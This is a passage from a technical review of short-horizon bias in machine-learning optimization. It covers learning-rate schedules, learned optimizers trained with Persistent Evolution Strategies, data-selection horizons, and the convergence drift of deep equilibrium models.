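These experiments optimized the meta-objective more thoroughly than a practical method would. A weaker meta-optimizer may get stuck at a learning rate that happens to work well, as Wu and colleagues saw in early trials. In that case, improving the meta-optimizer would make the trained network worse.

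### Bias without noise

Later work found similar reversals in noise-free problems that fall outside the conjugate gradient result. In *Adaptive Gradient Geometry with Memory*, Pepa, Marashli and colleagues (2026) let the optimizer choose between the ordinary gradient and a version that keeps only the sign of each component. In either case, a correction based on curvature and the previous direction keeps the step from undoing earlier progress. On a quadratic with curvatures 1, 4 and 16, a first step using the sign lowers the loss from 9.25 to 0.14, while one using the gradient lowers it to 0.99. But after the best available second step, the run that began with the sign step has 4.2 times the loss of the run that began with the gradient step. The first step also changes the direction the optimizer stores, which a one-step score does not measure.

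Learning-rate warmup, in which the rate rises gradually to its peak, is a more practical example. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained language models of 60 to 350 million parameters with different warmup lengths. At high peak rates, longer warmup was worse early and better later, even after both schedules had finished warming up. In the best runs of 128,000 updates, warmup took up 23% to 39% of training.

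Gradient descent on a noise-free quadratic reproduces the reversal. If the curvature is 1 and the peak rate is 1.9, each step at the peak multiplies the error by −0.9, so the error shrinks slowly while changing sign. A step at rate 1 would remove it. Warmup passes through rates near 1 on the way to the peak, but its lower rates slow progress in shallow directions. This model has no momentum, so the result does not conflict with the optimality of choosing the learning rate and momentum together greedily.

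Another difficulty in real networks is that the curvature changes in response to the learning rate. In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes mini-batch noise. They compared well-chosen constant rates with two classical tuners that pick each rate for its immediate effect on the loss. The tuners reduced the loss more on individual steps, but the constant rates reduced it more in the long run.

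At a constant rate α, the largest curvature in these networks tends to rise until it reaches about 2/α. Beyond that point the steps overshoot and oscillate, which pushes the weights back towards flatter regions. The greedy tuners keep the rate too low for this to happen, so the curvature keeps rising. They respond by lowering the rate further, and in one experiment it fell by three orders of magnitude. Roughly doubling the greedy rate kept training near the point where steps overshoot, and usually matched or beat the best constant rate. With mini-batches the advantage was weaker, and at some batch sizes the greedy rate did better than the doubled one.

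### The same tradeoff in language models

A high learning rate followed by a late drop, as in the two-direction example, is now a common way to train language models. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss surface to a valley with steep sides and a river along the bottom. A high rate makes the weights bounce between the sides while they move quickly downstream, so the loss stays above that of a more gradual schedule until the rate drops. The loss then falls sharply, often ending lower than it would under the gradual schedule.

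Bordelon and Mori (2026) calculate the best schedule for a linear model with noisy gradients and curvature that varies across directions in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*. When enough of the initial error lies in low-curvature directions, the best schedule stays at the highest stable rate and drops only near the end. Longer runs spend a smaller share of training on the drop. In easier problems, the rate should decline throughout. Both schedules depend on the length of the run, which a method that looks only a few steps ahead cannot take into account.

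Short tests also mislead people choosing between whole methods. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimizers and found that the ranking of any two can flip during training as the learning rate decays. They recommend comparing results only at the end of the planned run. Conversely, *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found that schedules tuned for long runs gave substantially higher loss at earlier points than schedules tuned for those shorter lengths.

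Wu and colleagues found that choosing the learning rate from short tests made it too small, but a later finding seems to contradict this. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024), Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues trained more than 250 language models and found that longer runs need smaller peak rates, which implies that a rate chosen from short tests will be too large. For large models, ten times as much training text roughly halves the best rate. They estimate that the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-1, which was trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), used a rate more than 2.5 times too high, though this extrapolates from runs of at most 100 billion tokens.

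The difference comes from what the short tests measure. Each run by Bjorck and colleagues has its own complete decay, so its final loss already includes the benefit of lowering the rate. Wu and colleagues score a small part of a longer run, before any later decay. Even the best constant rate can rise and then fall as runs get longer. In the two-direction example, by the same calculation as before, it is about 0.01 for 10 steps, 0.34 for 320 steps and 0.03 for 10,000. Very short runs gain little from progress in the shallow direction. Very long runs can complete that progress even at a low rate, and their remaining loss is mostly due to noise.

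Other results support the downward trend in language models, but its size varies. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls the trend robust at a fixed batch size and uses an exponent of about one third, close to that of Bjorck and colleagues. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports only a slight decline in models that use part of their weights for each token, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Bordelon and Mori found a shift in language models but none in image classifiers, as long as the rate decayed enough at the end.

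### Ways out

Wu and colleagues suggested removing one of the bias's two causes, uneven curvature or gradient noise. A preconditioner rescales the gradient so that different directions have similar curvature. Larger batches and variance-reduction techniques reduce the noise. Wu and colleagues left open whether existing methods could address either cause well enough.

The evidence since then is mixed. Wen and Hall found that the fastest optimizers in their comparison all use matrix preconditioners, but they still advise against judging optimizers before the end of training. The full-batch experiments of Roulet and colleagues are more direct evidence against relying on larger batches, because greedy tuning failed even without sampling noise.

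Bae, Vicol and colleagues (2022) instead change the short objective in *Amortized Proximal Optimization*. They measure the loss after one step, on the same mini-batch that supplied the gradient. To avoid the oversized steps that Wu and colleagues saw with a single mini-batch, they add penalties for moving the weights too far and for changing predictions on other data. With plain gradient descent, the tuned rates gave higher test accuracy than the best fixed rate on all four image-classification tasks, but matched or beat a hand-made decay schedule on only two. Bae and colleagues report no short-horizon bias in practice, but they chose the strength of the penalties by grid search, so information about long-run performance can enter through that search even though each adjustment is based on only one step.

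Learning rates can also be tuned by differentiating through the entire run. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) did this by carrying derivatives forward, as in the recursion for u, and sharing each hyperparameter across many steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) instead works backward through a full CIFAR-10 training run. After 50 adjustments to an initially constant rate, the schedule was as good as the best of more than 1,000 in a grid search. Each adjustment requires another complete run and a computationally demanding backward pass. The adjustments must also be made in sequence, while a grid search can run in parallel. The paper advises against using the method for a few well-studied settings like these.

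For large models, learning how the best setting changes with the horizon may be more practical. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula to runs of up to 32,000 updates and used it to choose warmup lengths for runs of 50,000 to 128,000. The resulting losses averaged 0.0016 above those of the best tested choice, compared with about 0.013 for the usual rule of spending 10% of the run on warmup. Bjorck and colleagues extrapolated learning rates in a similar way. For a 50-million-parameter model, they used tests on up to 100 billion tokens to predict the best rate at 200 to 800 billion to within about 15%. For learned optimizers, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) lengthens the horizon during meta-training, using Persistent Evolution Strategies to estimate the gradients.

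None of this is necessary when training in use will be as short as it was during tuning. In few-shot learning, a network has to adapt to a new task from a handful of examples, often in a few updates. If it will take five updates in use, the loss after five updates is the right meta-objective. Wu and colleagues define the bias to exclude such cases.

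## Learned optimizers: a biased gradient and a short objective are different faults

A learned optimizer replaces hand-written update rules such as Adam and Muon with a small neural network. One common design, small_fc, takes 39 input numbers for each weight of the network being trained, including the weight's gradient, several running averages and the number of steps so far. It outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight changes by −0.001·d·e^(0.001m). The version in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* has about 2,400 parameters and applies the same ones to every weight, so an optimizer trained on a tiny network can also run on a large one.

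Meta-training adjusts the optimizer's own weights, φ, much as meta-optimization adjusts a learning rate. The meta-objective is usually the sum of the losses over an inner run, in which the optimizer trains a network for hundreds or thousands of steps. The forward recursion that gave the exact slope for a single learning rate is impractical here because it would need a separate u, as large as the whole network, for each of the 2,400 weights in φ.

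### How truncation biases the meta-gradient

Each use of φ changes both the loss over the next few steps and the weights from which all later steps start. Truncated backpropagation differentiates through one short segment of the run at a time, so its gradient omits the effect of each use on losses in later segments.

Suppose φ is a single number, and raising it by 1 lowers the loss in the current segment by 1 but adds 3 to the loss in the next. Label φ as φ₁ where it is used in the first of two segments and φ₂ where it is used in the second, so the losses are L₁ = −φ₁ and L₂ = 3φ₁ − φ₂. Since φ₁ and φ₂ are the same number, the true derivative of the total loss is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, and training should lower φ. Truncated backpropagation omits the 3 and gets −2, so it raises φ.

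Differentiating through the whole run restores the missing term, but the gradient can still be hard to use. On a toy regression problem, Vicol and colleagues tuned a learning rate schedule with exact gradients, and the tuning got stuck because the meta-objective had many small bumps.

### Persistent Evolution Strategies

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient without backpropagation. They add random noise to φ, measure the loss, and multiply the noise by the loss. Averaged over many samples and divided by the variance of the noise, this product gives the gradient of a slightly smoothed loss, in which small bumps disappear. A full inner run for every estimate is expensive, but cutting the run into segments with fresh noise brings truncation bias back. Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES) removes this bias by keeping a record of the earlier noise:

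1. Start P copies of the inner run. Give each copy its own network and a running sum ξ, set to zero.
2. Draw a random perturbation ε for each copy, with variance σ². Pair the copies so that one gets ε and the other −ε, which reduces the variance of the estimate.
3. Train each copy for one short segment using φ + ε, starting from the weights its previous segment produced.
4. Add ε to that copy's ξ.
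5. Form the estimate, update φ, and return to step 2. When an inner run reaches its full length, start a new one and reset ξ.

The estimate is

ĝ = (1/(Pσ²)) · Σ ξ_i L_i, for i = 1 to P,

where L_i is the loss of copy i over the current segment and ξ_i is the sum of all its perturbations since the inner run began. The truncated version multiplies the loss by the latest ε alone, and starts each segment from a shared state that contains no earlier noise.

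In the two-segment example, the average of ε₁L₁/σ² is −1. The second loss depends on both perturbations, so the average of (ε₁ + ε₂)L₂/σ² is 3 − 1 = 2. The total is 1, as it should be. If the second segment uses only ε₂, the 3 is lost again.

The proof that PES is unbiased assumes φ stays fixed throughout the run, but in practice φ changes after every segment, so each copy carries a state that older values of φ helped produce. Vicol and colleagues note that a small meta-learning rate limits this error. Variance is another problem. When they split a text sequence into more segments, the variance of the estimate first fell and then grew linearly with the number of segments.

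They then meta-trained an optimizer on inner runs of 1,000 steps, updating it after every four steps. PES reached a lower loss than truncated evolution strategies and gave more consistent results across starting values of φ. They also tuned the same kind of MNIST learning rate schedule as Wu and colleagues, over 5,000 steps split into segments of 10 or 100. The truncated method converged to poor schedules, while PES found the region of good schedules with both segment lengths.

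### A short inner run is still a short objective

PES succeeded on MNIST because the meta-objective added up the losses from all 5,000 steps, even though each segment was short. If the inner run in the two-segment example ends after its first segment, the meta-objective is −φ. Its exact derivative is −1, and the PES estimate also averages −1. Meta-training raises φ, and the added loss of 3 appears only when someone runs the optimizer for longer. An unbiased gradient of a short objective still produces a short-sighted optimizer, just as exact derivatives did for learning rates in the noisy quadratic problem.

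Inner runs are often much shorter than the training runs people want to use the optimizer for. A common recipe draws their length from a log-uniform distribution between 100 and 2,000 steps, which makes shorter lengths more likely. Half the runs end before step 450, and only 16% of all inner steps come after step 1,000. By comparison, training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model in the experiments below takes about 19,000 steps.

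The optimizer's inputs also change in longer runs. One of the step-count features in small_fc is tanh(n/10,000 − 1), where n is the step number. It stays between −0.76 and −0.66 during the first 2,000 steps, but reaches 0.72 by step 19,000. Meta-training on short runs doesn't include such values.

### Leaving the step size to the user

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) keeps the short inner runs but gives the optimizer less to learn. Its network outputs only a direction for each weight. For weight matrices, the optimizer then applies the same kind of polynomial that Muon uses and rescales the result to a standard size. The user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam.

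Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with 8×8-pixel images. It used PES with segments of 50 steps and inner runs of at most 2,000 steps. The optimizer then trained an image model for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest inner run, and beat a tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step). On the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the better of two Celo2 variants reached a loss of 3.3559, virtually tied with Muon's 3.3564.

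Experiments on learning rates suggest that short-horizon bias may affect the choice of step size more than any other part of an optimizer. Celo2 removes that choice from meta-training. In a test on a 30-million-parameter language model, letting the network also output a magnitude raised the loss from 3.81 to 3.90. This is consistent with short-horizon bias, but the test did not vary the length of the inner runs, so the magnitude output may have raised the loss for another reason.

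Longer inner runs alone don't solve the problem either. VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer that sets its own step size, was meta-trained for 4,000 TPU-months on inner runs of up to 200,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues report that it still failed to generalize to models above 600 million parameters.

### ELO: starting where earlier runs went wrong

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* changes which steps the objective covers. Its method, ELO, uses the same four image tasks and 50-step segments as Celo2. After each inner run, ELO saves the state at the step with the lowest loss, just before progress stalled or reversed. The next run resumes from a saved state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts from random weights. Because a resumed run can supply the next saved state, a chain of runs can extend far beyond 2,000 steps. In a test with a resume probability of 0.9,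 the chain reached step 91,221.

ELO saves the PES sums with the network, and the paper proves that, for quadratic losses, the gradient estimate stays unbiased when training resumes from this saved state. The earlier recipe also used PES, so ELO's improvement must have other causes, including the shift of meta-training towards later steps.

Late states are hard to train on while the optimizer is still poor, because its errors have had time to accumulate. Resuming alone produced large, noisy meta-gradients and an optimizer that transferred badly. ELO therefore starts by training the learned optimizer to imitate an expert, a hand-designed optimizer such as AdamW or Muon. At first the inner network follows the expert's updates, and the meta-objective rewards φ for matching their direction and size. During meta-training, the inner network gradually switches to the learned optimizer's updates,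 and the objective shifts from imitation to the learned optimizer's own training loss. Imitation alone improved the result. Adding resumed runs improved it further, and the advantage grew later in training.

ELO has the largest effect on small_fc, which still controls its own update size. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, small_fc trained a vision transformer to 32% accuracy in 50,000 steps, and the ELO version trained it to 75%. Celo2 improved only from 75.9% to 76.4%, while AdamW reached 74.0%.

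On GPT-2 language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, the ELO version of Celo2 achieved a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. All three models trained for 18,000 to 20,000 steps, so a longer horizon cannot explain Muon's advantage on the largest one. According to the paper, its optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. Meta-training took 6 hours and 25 minutes on one H100 GPU and used only networks with a single layer of width 32.

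The result at 124 million parameters is not a fully independent test, because the final resume probability was chosen using the loss on that same model. The comparison is fairer because the weight decay for AdamW and Muon was also tuned on it. A shorter test would have led to a different resume probability, since 0.1 gave the lowest loss on a 10,000-step image task, while the 19,000-step GPT-2 run favored higher values.

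### Choosing training data with short inner runs

The same methods can choose training data. The tuned quantities are then weights on the examples or sources, and the meta-objective is the loss on a separate target dataset. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* also uses its exact gradients this way, with models of up to 2 billion parameters. Many methods that use less compute optimize the loss only one or a few updates ahead.

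Das, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Less is More* how this can select the wrong data. Their model has one weight, θ. One data source pulls it towards 0, which is also the target, and another pulls it towards 1. The right choice is to use only the first source. But if training starts at θ = −10, the second source has the steeper gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the first source moves θ to −9, and one step on the second moves it to −8.9, which is closer to the target.

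If training uses only one source throughout, the second source looks better through step 28, and the first is better from step 29 on. Das and colleagues prove that, from a distant enough start, adjusting the data weights after every step drives the weight on the right source to 0. This example has no noise, and the one-step derivative is exact.

With a fixed budget of N training updates, a longer horizon leaves fewer chances to adjust the data weights. Das and colleagues show that for strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum, the best horizon grows like log N with exact gradients and like √(N log N) with noisy ones. They also found that intermediate horizons worked best in a small MNIST experiment. They leave the analysis of losses like those of large neural networks to future work.

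In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested longer horizons on reward models, which score chatbot answers according to human preferences. They typically differentiated through segments covering 5% to 10% of training. On science, mathematics and coding questions, the learned data weights reduced the loss of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 0.663 to 0.557, compared with 0.693 for guessing between two answers. Segments of only a few steps gave significantly worse results. The data weights learned from segments on the small model also improved complete training runs of models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

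A very short horizon worked well in *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), which trained a network to score text by differentiating through two updates of a language model. Using four or eight updates gave similar results. Filtering data with these scores helped in full training runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters. In the best case, it saved 46.6% of the computation needed to match the unfiltered run. That figure accounts for the computation used to filter the data but not to train the scorer, which took about 58% as much as one 1-billion-parameter run. The gains were small on a dataset that was already well filtered.

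The type of data may explain the difference. DataRater mostly learned to reject text with encoding errors, scanning errors or irrelevant content, which is unhelpful both immediately and later. Driss and colleagues adapted general preference data to a specialized target, where an example's immediate effect may be a poorer guide to its eventual value. Calian and colleagues also kept their inner models training between windows and restarted them periodically, so the two-update windows covered many stages of training. But they tested no window longer than eight updates, so their result does not rule out a benefit from much longer ones.

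Developers also compare datasets by training small models on each. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Training the small models at a very low learning rate gave a ranking of 23 datasets close to that from tuned 1-billion-parameter models (rank correlation above 0.95). At such a rate, the comparison depends mainly on how well the training gradient aligns with the validation gradient. The same alignment misleads the one-step method in the example from Das and colleagues, so its success here depends on the data and models.

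### Choosing hyperparameters for a longer run

Settings from a short run can carry over to a much longer one if the developer adjusts them for its length. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, tuned a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens and transferred the settings to a run with about 600 times the computation. Their rule divides the learning rate by √m when the amount of training text grows by a factor of m at a fixed batch size, and also adjusts weight decay and the optimizer's averaging rates.

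The right adjustment to the learning rate depends on what else changes. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) obtains rules from theoretical bounds on the loss. Under these rules, when the amount of training text grows tenfold, the learning rate falls to 56% of its old value if the batch size also grows optimally, and to 26% if momentum is retuned too.

Some comparisons made early in training still hold later. Topollai and Choromanska ranked warmup lengths just before the final learning rate decay and again after it, and the order mostly stayed the same. The test used one 100-million-parameter model and one random seed. Where the order changed, longer warmups ranked higher after the decay.

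Other effects take most of a run to appear. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 28,000 updates and applied weight decay only during the first 44%. When they turned it off, the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without decay. The model caught up only after 73% of training, or about 20,400 updates, and finished with a loss 0.0275 lower. Even a comparison at 20,000 updates would have led them to reject this setting. They had chosen it based on the final loss of complete runs with a 162-million-parameter model.

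Weight decay left the weights much smaller, while Muon's updates stayed about the same size, so each later update changed the weights by a larger proportion. To test this explanation on the smaller model, Arefin and colleagues held the size of the weights fixed and reproduced only the proportional changes from the two runs. The difference in final loss was 0.022, close to the original 0.017. About four-fifths of that difference came from updates made after weight decay had ended.

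## Equilibrium models and the drift towards fixed points that are hard to reach

An equilibrium model's output is defined as the fixed point of its update rule, so the number of steps a solver takes should not affect the answer as long as the solver reaches that point. The fixed point tends to become harder to find as training goes on, however, and eventually the solver stops before reaching it. The loss is then computed on an unfinished state, as it is in a network with a fixed number of loops.

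### Finding the output

The fixed point z* satisfies f(z*, x) = z*. In 2019, Bai and colleagues rewrote this as g(z) = f(z, x) − z = 0, which turns the forward pass into a search for a root of g, a value at which g equals zero. The simplest way to search is to apply f repeatedly, but this can fail where a better method succeeds. For example, f(z) = 3z − 2 has a fixed point at 1, but applying it repeatedly from 1.1 gives 1.3, 1.9 and 3.7. Newton's method, applied to g(z) = 2z − 2, reaches 1 in one step.

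Newton's method needs the inverse of a Jacobian, which is too large to compute when the state has many thousands of components. Bai and colleagues therefore used Broyden's method, which estimates the inverse from how g changed over earlier steps and evaluates f only once per step. Step K + 1 in such a model is another solver step, which usually differs from applying f again.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words, an equilibrium transformer reached a perplexity of 24.2 and used 2.7 GB of memory in training. A 16-layer transformer of similar size reached 24.3 and used 8.5 GB. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, and a perplexity of 24 is as bad as guessing evenly among 24 words.

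### A gradient that assumes the solver has finished

The memory saving comes from the implicit function theorem, which differentiates the equation z* = f(z*, x) instead of the steps that led to z*. A change in the weights w moves z* directly, through f, and also indirectly, because f takes z* as its input:

dz*/dw = J · dz*/dw + ∂f/∂w

Solving for dz*/dw and multiplying by the derivative of the loss L gives the gradient:

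dL/dw = dL/dz* · (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂w

A second solver searches for the vector u that satisfies u = uJ + dL/dz*, which avoids inverting I − J. The gradient is then u · ∂f/∂w. This calculation does not require the intermediate states, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

The starting equation holds only at a fixed point. At any other state, the formula generally gives neither that state's derivative nor the fixed point's. For example, for the rule ½z² + w, with w = 0.48 and a start at 0, J equals the current state z.

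| Steps | State | True derivative of that state | Value of the formula there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.657 | 1.88 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 0.778 | 3.75 | 4.51 |
| No limit | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |

Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023), in *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, call the formula a heuristic when the solver stops early, and note that following it may not lower the loss. This risk grows as J approaches 1, because a small error in J can then produce a very large error in the gradient. The factor 1/(1 − J) is 5 at J = 0.8 and 100 at J = 0.99, and it is negative when J exceeds 1.

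### How the solver runs out of steps

Bai and colleagues noticed in 2019 that the number of Broyden steps rose gradually during training. In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) found that as a model becomes more accurate, its solver needs more steps to reach the same tolerance. By the end of training, some models need over three times as many. The number of steps grows even in designs that guarantee convergence.

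The Jacobian of f may explain why fixed points become harder to reach, since convergence slows as its spectral radius approaches 1. For a solver that simply repeats f, reducing a small error a thousandfold takes 31 steps at a spectral radius of 0.8, 96 at 0.93 and 688 at 0.99. Broyden's method is usually faster, but it also has more trouble with a badly behaved Jacobian. Bai and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and without proof, that training pushes the model in this direction because training favors deeper computation.

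Developers cap the number of solver steps to limit the compute used in training. Once the solver regularly hits the cap, training computes the loss from a state that is not a fixed point. The backward solver has a cap too, and its equation contains the same Jacobian, so its solution u is also inaccurate. The resulting noise in the gradient can destabilize the weights further. The ordinary loss has no term that keeps the Jacobian small.

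On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues measured the relative residual, which is the size of f(z, x) − z divided by the size of f(z, x). With a fixed cap on solver iterations, the residual grew during training in both the forward and backward solvers, then leveled off at a high value. The Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, also grew. The trained model was still about as accurate as one trained to keep its Jacobian small, so a large residual does not by itself mean poor accuracy at the cap.

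The consequences were more serious on WikiText-103. The equilibrium transformer reached a perplexity of 24.0 with a cap of 30 steps and a worse 26.0 with a cap of 20, and it diverged with a cap of 15. In another run, with a cap of 16, the spectral radius exploded early in training and the perplexity exploded soon after.

Small changes to the architecture had similar effects even at the larger cap. Without weight normalization, which controls the length of each weight vector separately from its direction, the solver collapsed after about 18,000 updates. Layer normalization rescales activations to a standard size, and moving it away from the end of the block made the model diverge after about 25,000 updates. A full training run takes 250,000 updates, so a short trial would not have revealed either failure. Weight decay did not help either, and in one run perplexity rose above 500 after 50,000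 updates.

### Three changes that the word drift can describe

*The residual grows during training.* This compares different weights after the same number of solver steps. The measurements on CIFAR-10 show it directly.

*The fixed point differs from the state used to compute the loss.* The weights stay the same in this case. A nonzero residual means that the state is not a fixed point, but a small residual does not mean that a fixed point is close, as the rule 0.99z + 0.01 shows. The distance is roughly (I − J)⁻¹ times the residual. The residuals that Bai and colleagues report show that this gap exists, but not how much it changes the model's answers.

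Ramzi and colleagues took trained equilibrium models for four tasks and changed only the number of solver steps at test time. The tasks were ImageNet classification, labeling the pixels of street scenes, predicting text from Wikipedia, and estimating motion between video frames. When the models ran for more steps than in training, their states moved closer to a fixed point, but performance stayed about the same. The motion model got slightly worse at first and better after a very large number of steps, with no clear trend. Running for fewer steps than in training almost always made results worse.

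These tests show that the gap was real and that further steps reduced it, without much benefit or harm. Ramzi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with a theorem about linear update rules and squared error. If the weights can fit every training target at step K, the loss is already at its minimum there, so no other number of steps can lower it.

They also prove that, under the same conditions and once K is large enough, training with the implicit formula leads to the same solution as differentiating through the steps. This happens because the formula differentiates the fixed point but still computes the error from the state where the iteration stopped. With the earlier rule 0.9z + w, if training compares z_3 with 1, the exact gradient is 2.71(z_3 − 1) and the implicit formula gives 10(z_3 − 1). Both are zero at w = 0.369, where the fixed point is 3.69. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with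 18 solver steps, networks trained with the implicit formula were no more robust to a change in the number of steps than networks trained by unrolling.

The theorem concerns the training loss, and real equilibrium models only come close to meeting its conditions. The ImageNet model, for example, classified about 90% of its training images correctly. When the weights cannot fit all the training data, more steps can still help. In few-shot learning on sine curves, Ramzi and colleagues got the best test results with far more inner steps than in training, though still before convergence. The benefit shrank when there were fewer training tasks and the model could fit them more closely. Their results don't contradict the gains that Anil and colleagues found in path-independent networks, because those networks were tested on harder problems than they were trained on.

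A flat curve can also mean that the solver contributes nothing. *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization* (2026) describes an equilibrium model for reasoning about graphs that starts its solver from a learned initial state. Passing that state straight to the output layer, without running the solver, left accuracy unchanged in every run. Accuracy was also the same at every solver tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. Yet 99.9% of the runs hit the iteration cap, and the number of steps had almost no correlation with the distance the model had to find in the graph. Skipping the solver directly tests whether a model is using its iterations, whereas a long solve and stable accuracy are not enough to show that it is.

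### Penalizing the Jacobian

To remedy this, Bai and colleagues add the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian to the loss. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral radius, so reducing it also limits the spectral radius. The full Jacobian J is too large to write out, but ‖εᵀJ‖² is an unbiased estimate of its squared norm when ε is a random vector of independent standard normal numbers. For example, if J has 0.9 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, εᵀJ is (0.9ε₁, 0.5ε₂), and its squared length averages 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06.

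One random vector is usually enough for the estimate, which takes about as much work to compute as one step of the backward solver. Bai and colleagues also applied the penalty to only a random 5% to 40% of the updates, depending on the task. Training memory rose by 25% to 30%, but remained about half that of a comparable layered transformer.

| Task | Without penalty | Same model stopped early | Trained with penalty |
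|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 24.0 at 30 steps | 29.2 at 12 steps | 24.9 at 12 steps |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.6% at 17 steps | 89.1% at 6 steps | 93.1% at 6 steps |

The penalty made the models two to three times faster with a small loss in quality. With it, the transformer that had diverged when layer normalization was moved reached a perplexity of 24.5. On ImageNet, the penalty cut a small model's steps from 27 to 14, and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%.

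Bai and colleagues also measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each of the first six steps. With a medium penalty, it was 85.8% after one step, 91.5% after two, 93.0% after four and 93.1% after six. With a penalty one-sixth as strong, accuracy was only 82.4% after one step and was still improving at six, when it reached 92.9%. Doubling the medium penalty made accuracy level off at 92.7%, because the penalty constrained the model too much.

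The penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and the Jacobian norm still grew during training. The norm is also only a loose guide to convergence. A diagonal Jacobian with 100 entries of 0.5 has a Frobenius norm of 5, even though errors halve at every step. The penalty also can't remove the need for steps that carry information across the input. If each application of f carries information two pixels further in every direction, six applications carry it only 12 pixels, a small part of a 1024-pixel image. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason ImageNet needed more steps than CIFAR-10.

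*Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) takes another approach, training a network to jump straight to the fixed point. On ImageNet, the network reached 47.1% accuracy with one evaluation and 74.0% with eight. A standard multiscale equilibrium model, which processes an image at several resolutions at once, reached 71.3% with eight.

### Designs that guarantee convergence

Some architectures guarantee a unique fixed point whatever the weights, whereas a penalty only encourages good behavior. One example is the monotone equilibrium network, which Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020. In one dimension, its constraint keeps the slope of f below 1. The difference f(z) − z then always falls as z rises, so it crosses zero exactly once, at the fixed point. The slope can still be strongly negative. If it is, repeating f would diverge, so the model needs a suitable solver.

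The monotonicity constraint makes the networks use their weights less efficiently. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) compares single-resolution models on CIFAR-10. A monotone network needed 854,000 parameters to reach 82.0% accuracy, while an ordinary equilibrium model reached 82.2% with 170,000. Even when a solver is guaranteed to converge eventually, it may reach the iteration cap first.

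A contraction also guarantees a speed of convergence. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) redesigns a multiscale model so that its developer can set an upper bound L on the factor by which one application of f multiplies the distance between two states. If L is below 1, f is a contraction, and both the forward and backward solvers are guaranteed to converge.

The largest gain came from changing the normalization layers. Standard group normalization divides by the standard deviation of the activations, which can greatly enlarge small differences when that deviation is close to zero. Sato and Iiduka's version only subtracts the mean. They also limited the size of the convolution weights, reduced the slope of the activation function, and replaced sums of old and new values with weighted averages.

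| Model on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Forward evaluations at test time | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard multiscale model | 93.23% | 18.0 | 1× |
| L = 14.43 | 93.73% | 15.5 | 1.28× |
| L = 1.0 | 91.44% | 4.8 | 3.33× |
| L = 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75× |

At the fastest setting, the error rate rises from 6.8% to 9.5%, although Sato and Iiduka describe the loss of accuracy as minor. The most accurate version had no guarantee of convergence. At L = 0.03, two applications of f shrink any difference between starting states to less than a thousandth of its size. Much of the speed therefore comes from giving up the long computation that equilibrium models were supposed to provide.

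The bound is also stricter than it needs to be. Removing the limit on the convolution weights from the L = 1.0 model raised accuracy to 91.94% and made training slightly faster, although the theory no longer guaranteed convergence.

### Cheaper gradients and exact ones

The backward solver takes a large share of the training time, and several methods replace it with an approximation. Nguyen and Mauch (2022), in *Efficient Training of Deep Equilibrium Models*, compare three:

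- Jacobian-free backpropagation replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which amounts to keeping only the last step's contribution to the gradient.
- The phantom gradient adds up a few terms of a damped series for the inverse, typically five.
- Nguyen and Mauch's own method reuses the estimate of the inverse that Broyden's method has already built in the forward pass.

The identity and phantom gradient approximations are least accurate when J is close to 1, and the drift moves J towards 1. At J = 0.5 the exact factor is 2, while the identity gives 1 and the phantom gradient, at its usual settings, gives 1.53. At J = 0.9 the exact factor is 10, while the identity still gives 1 and the phantom gradient gives 2.26.

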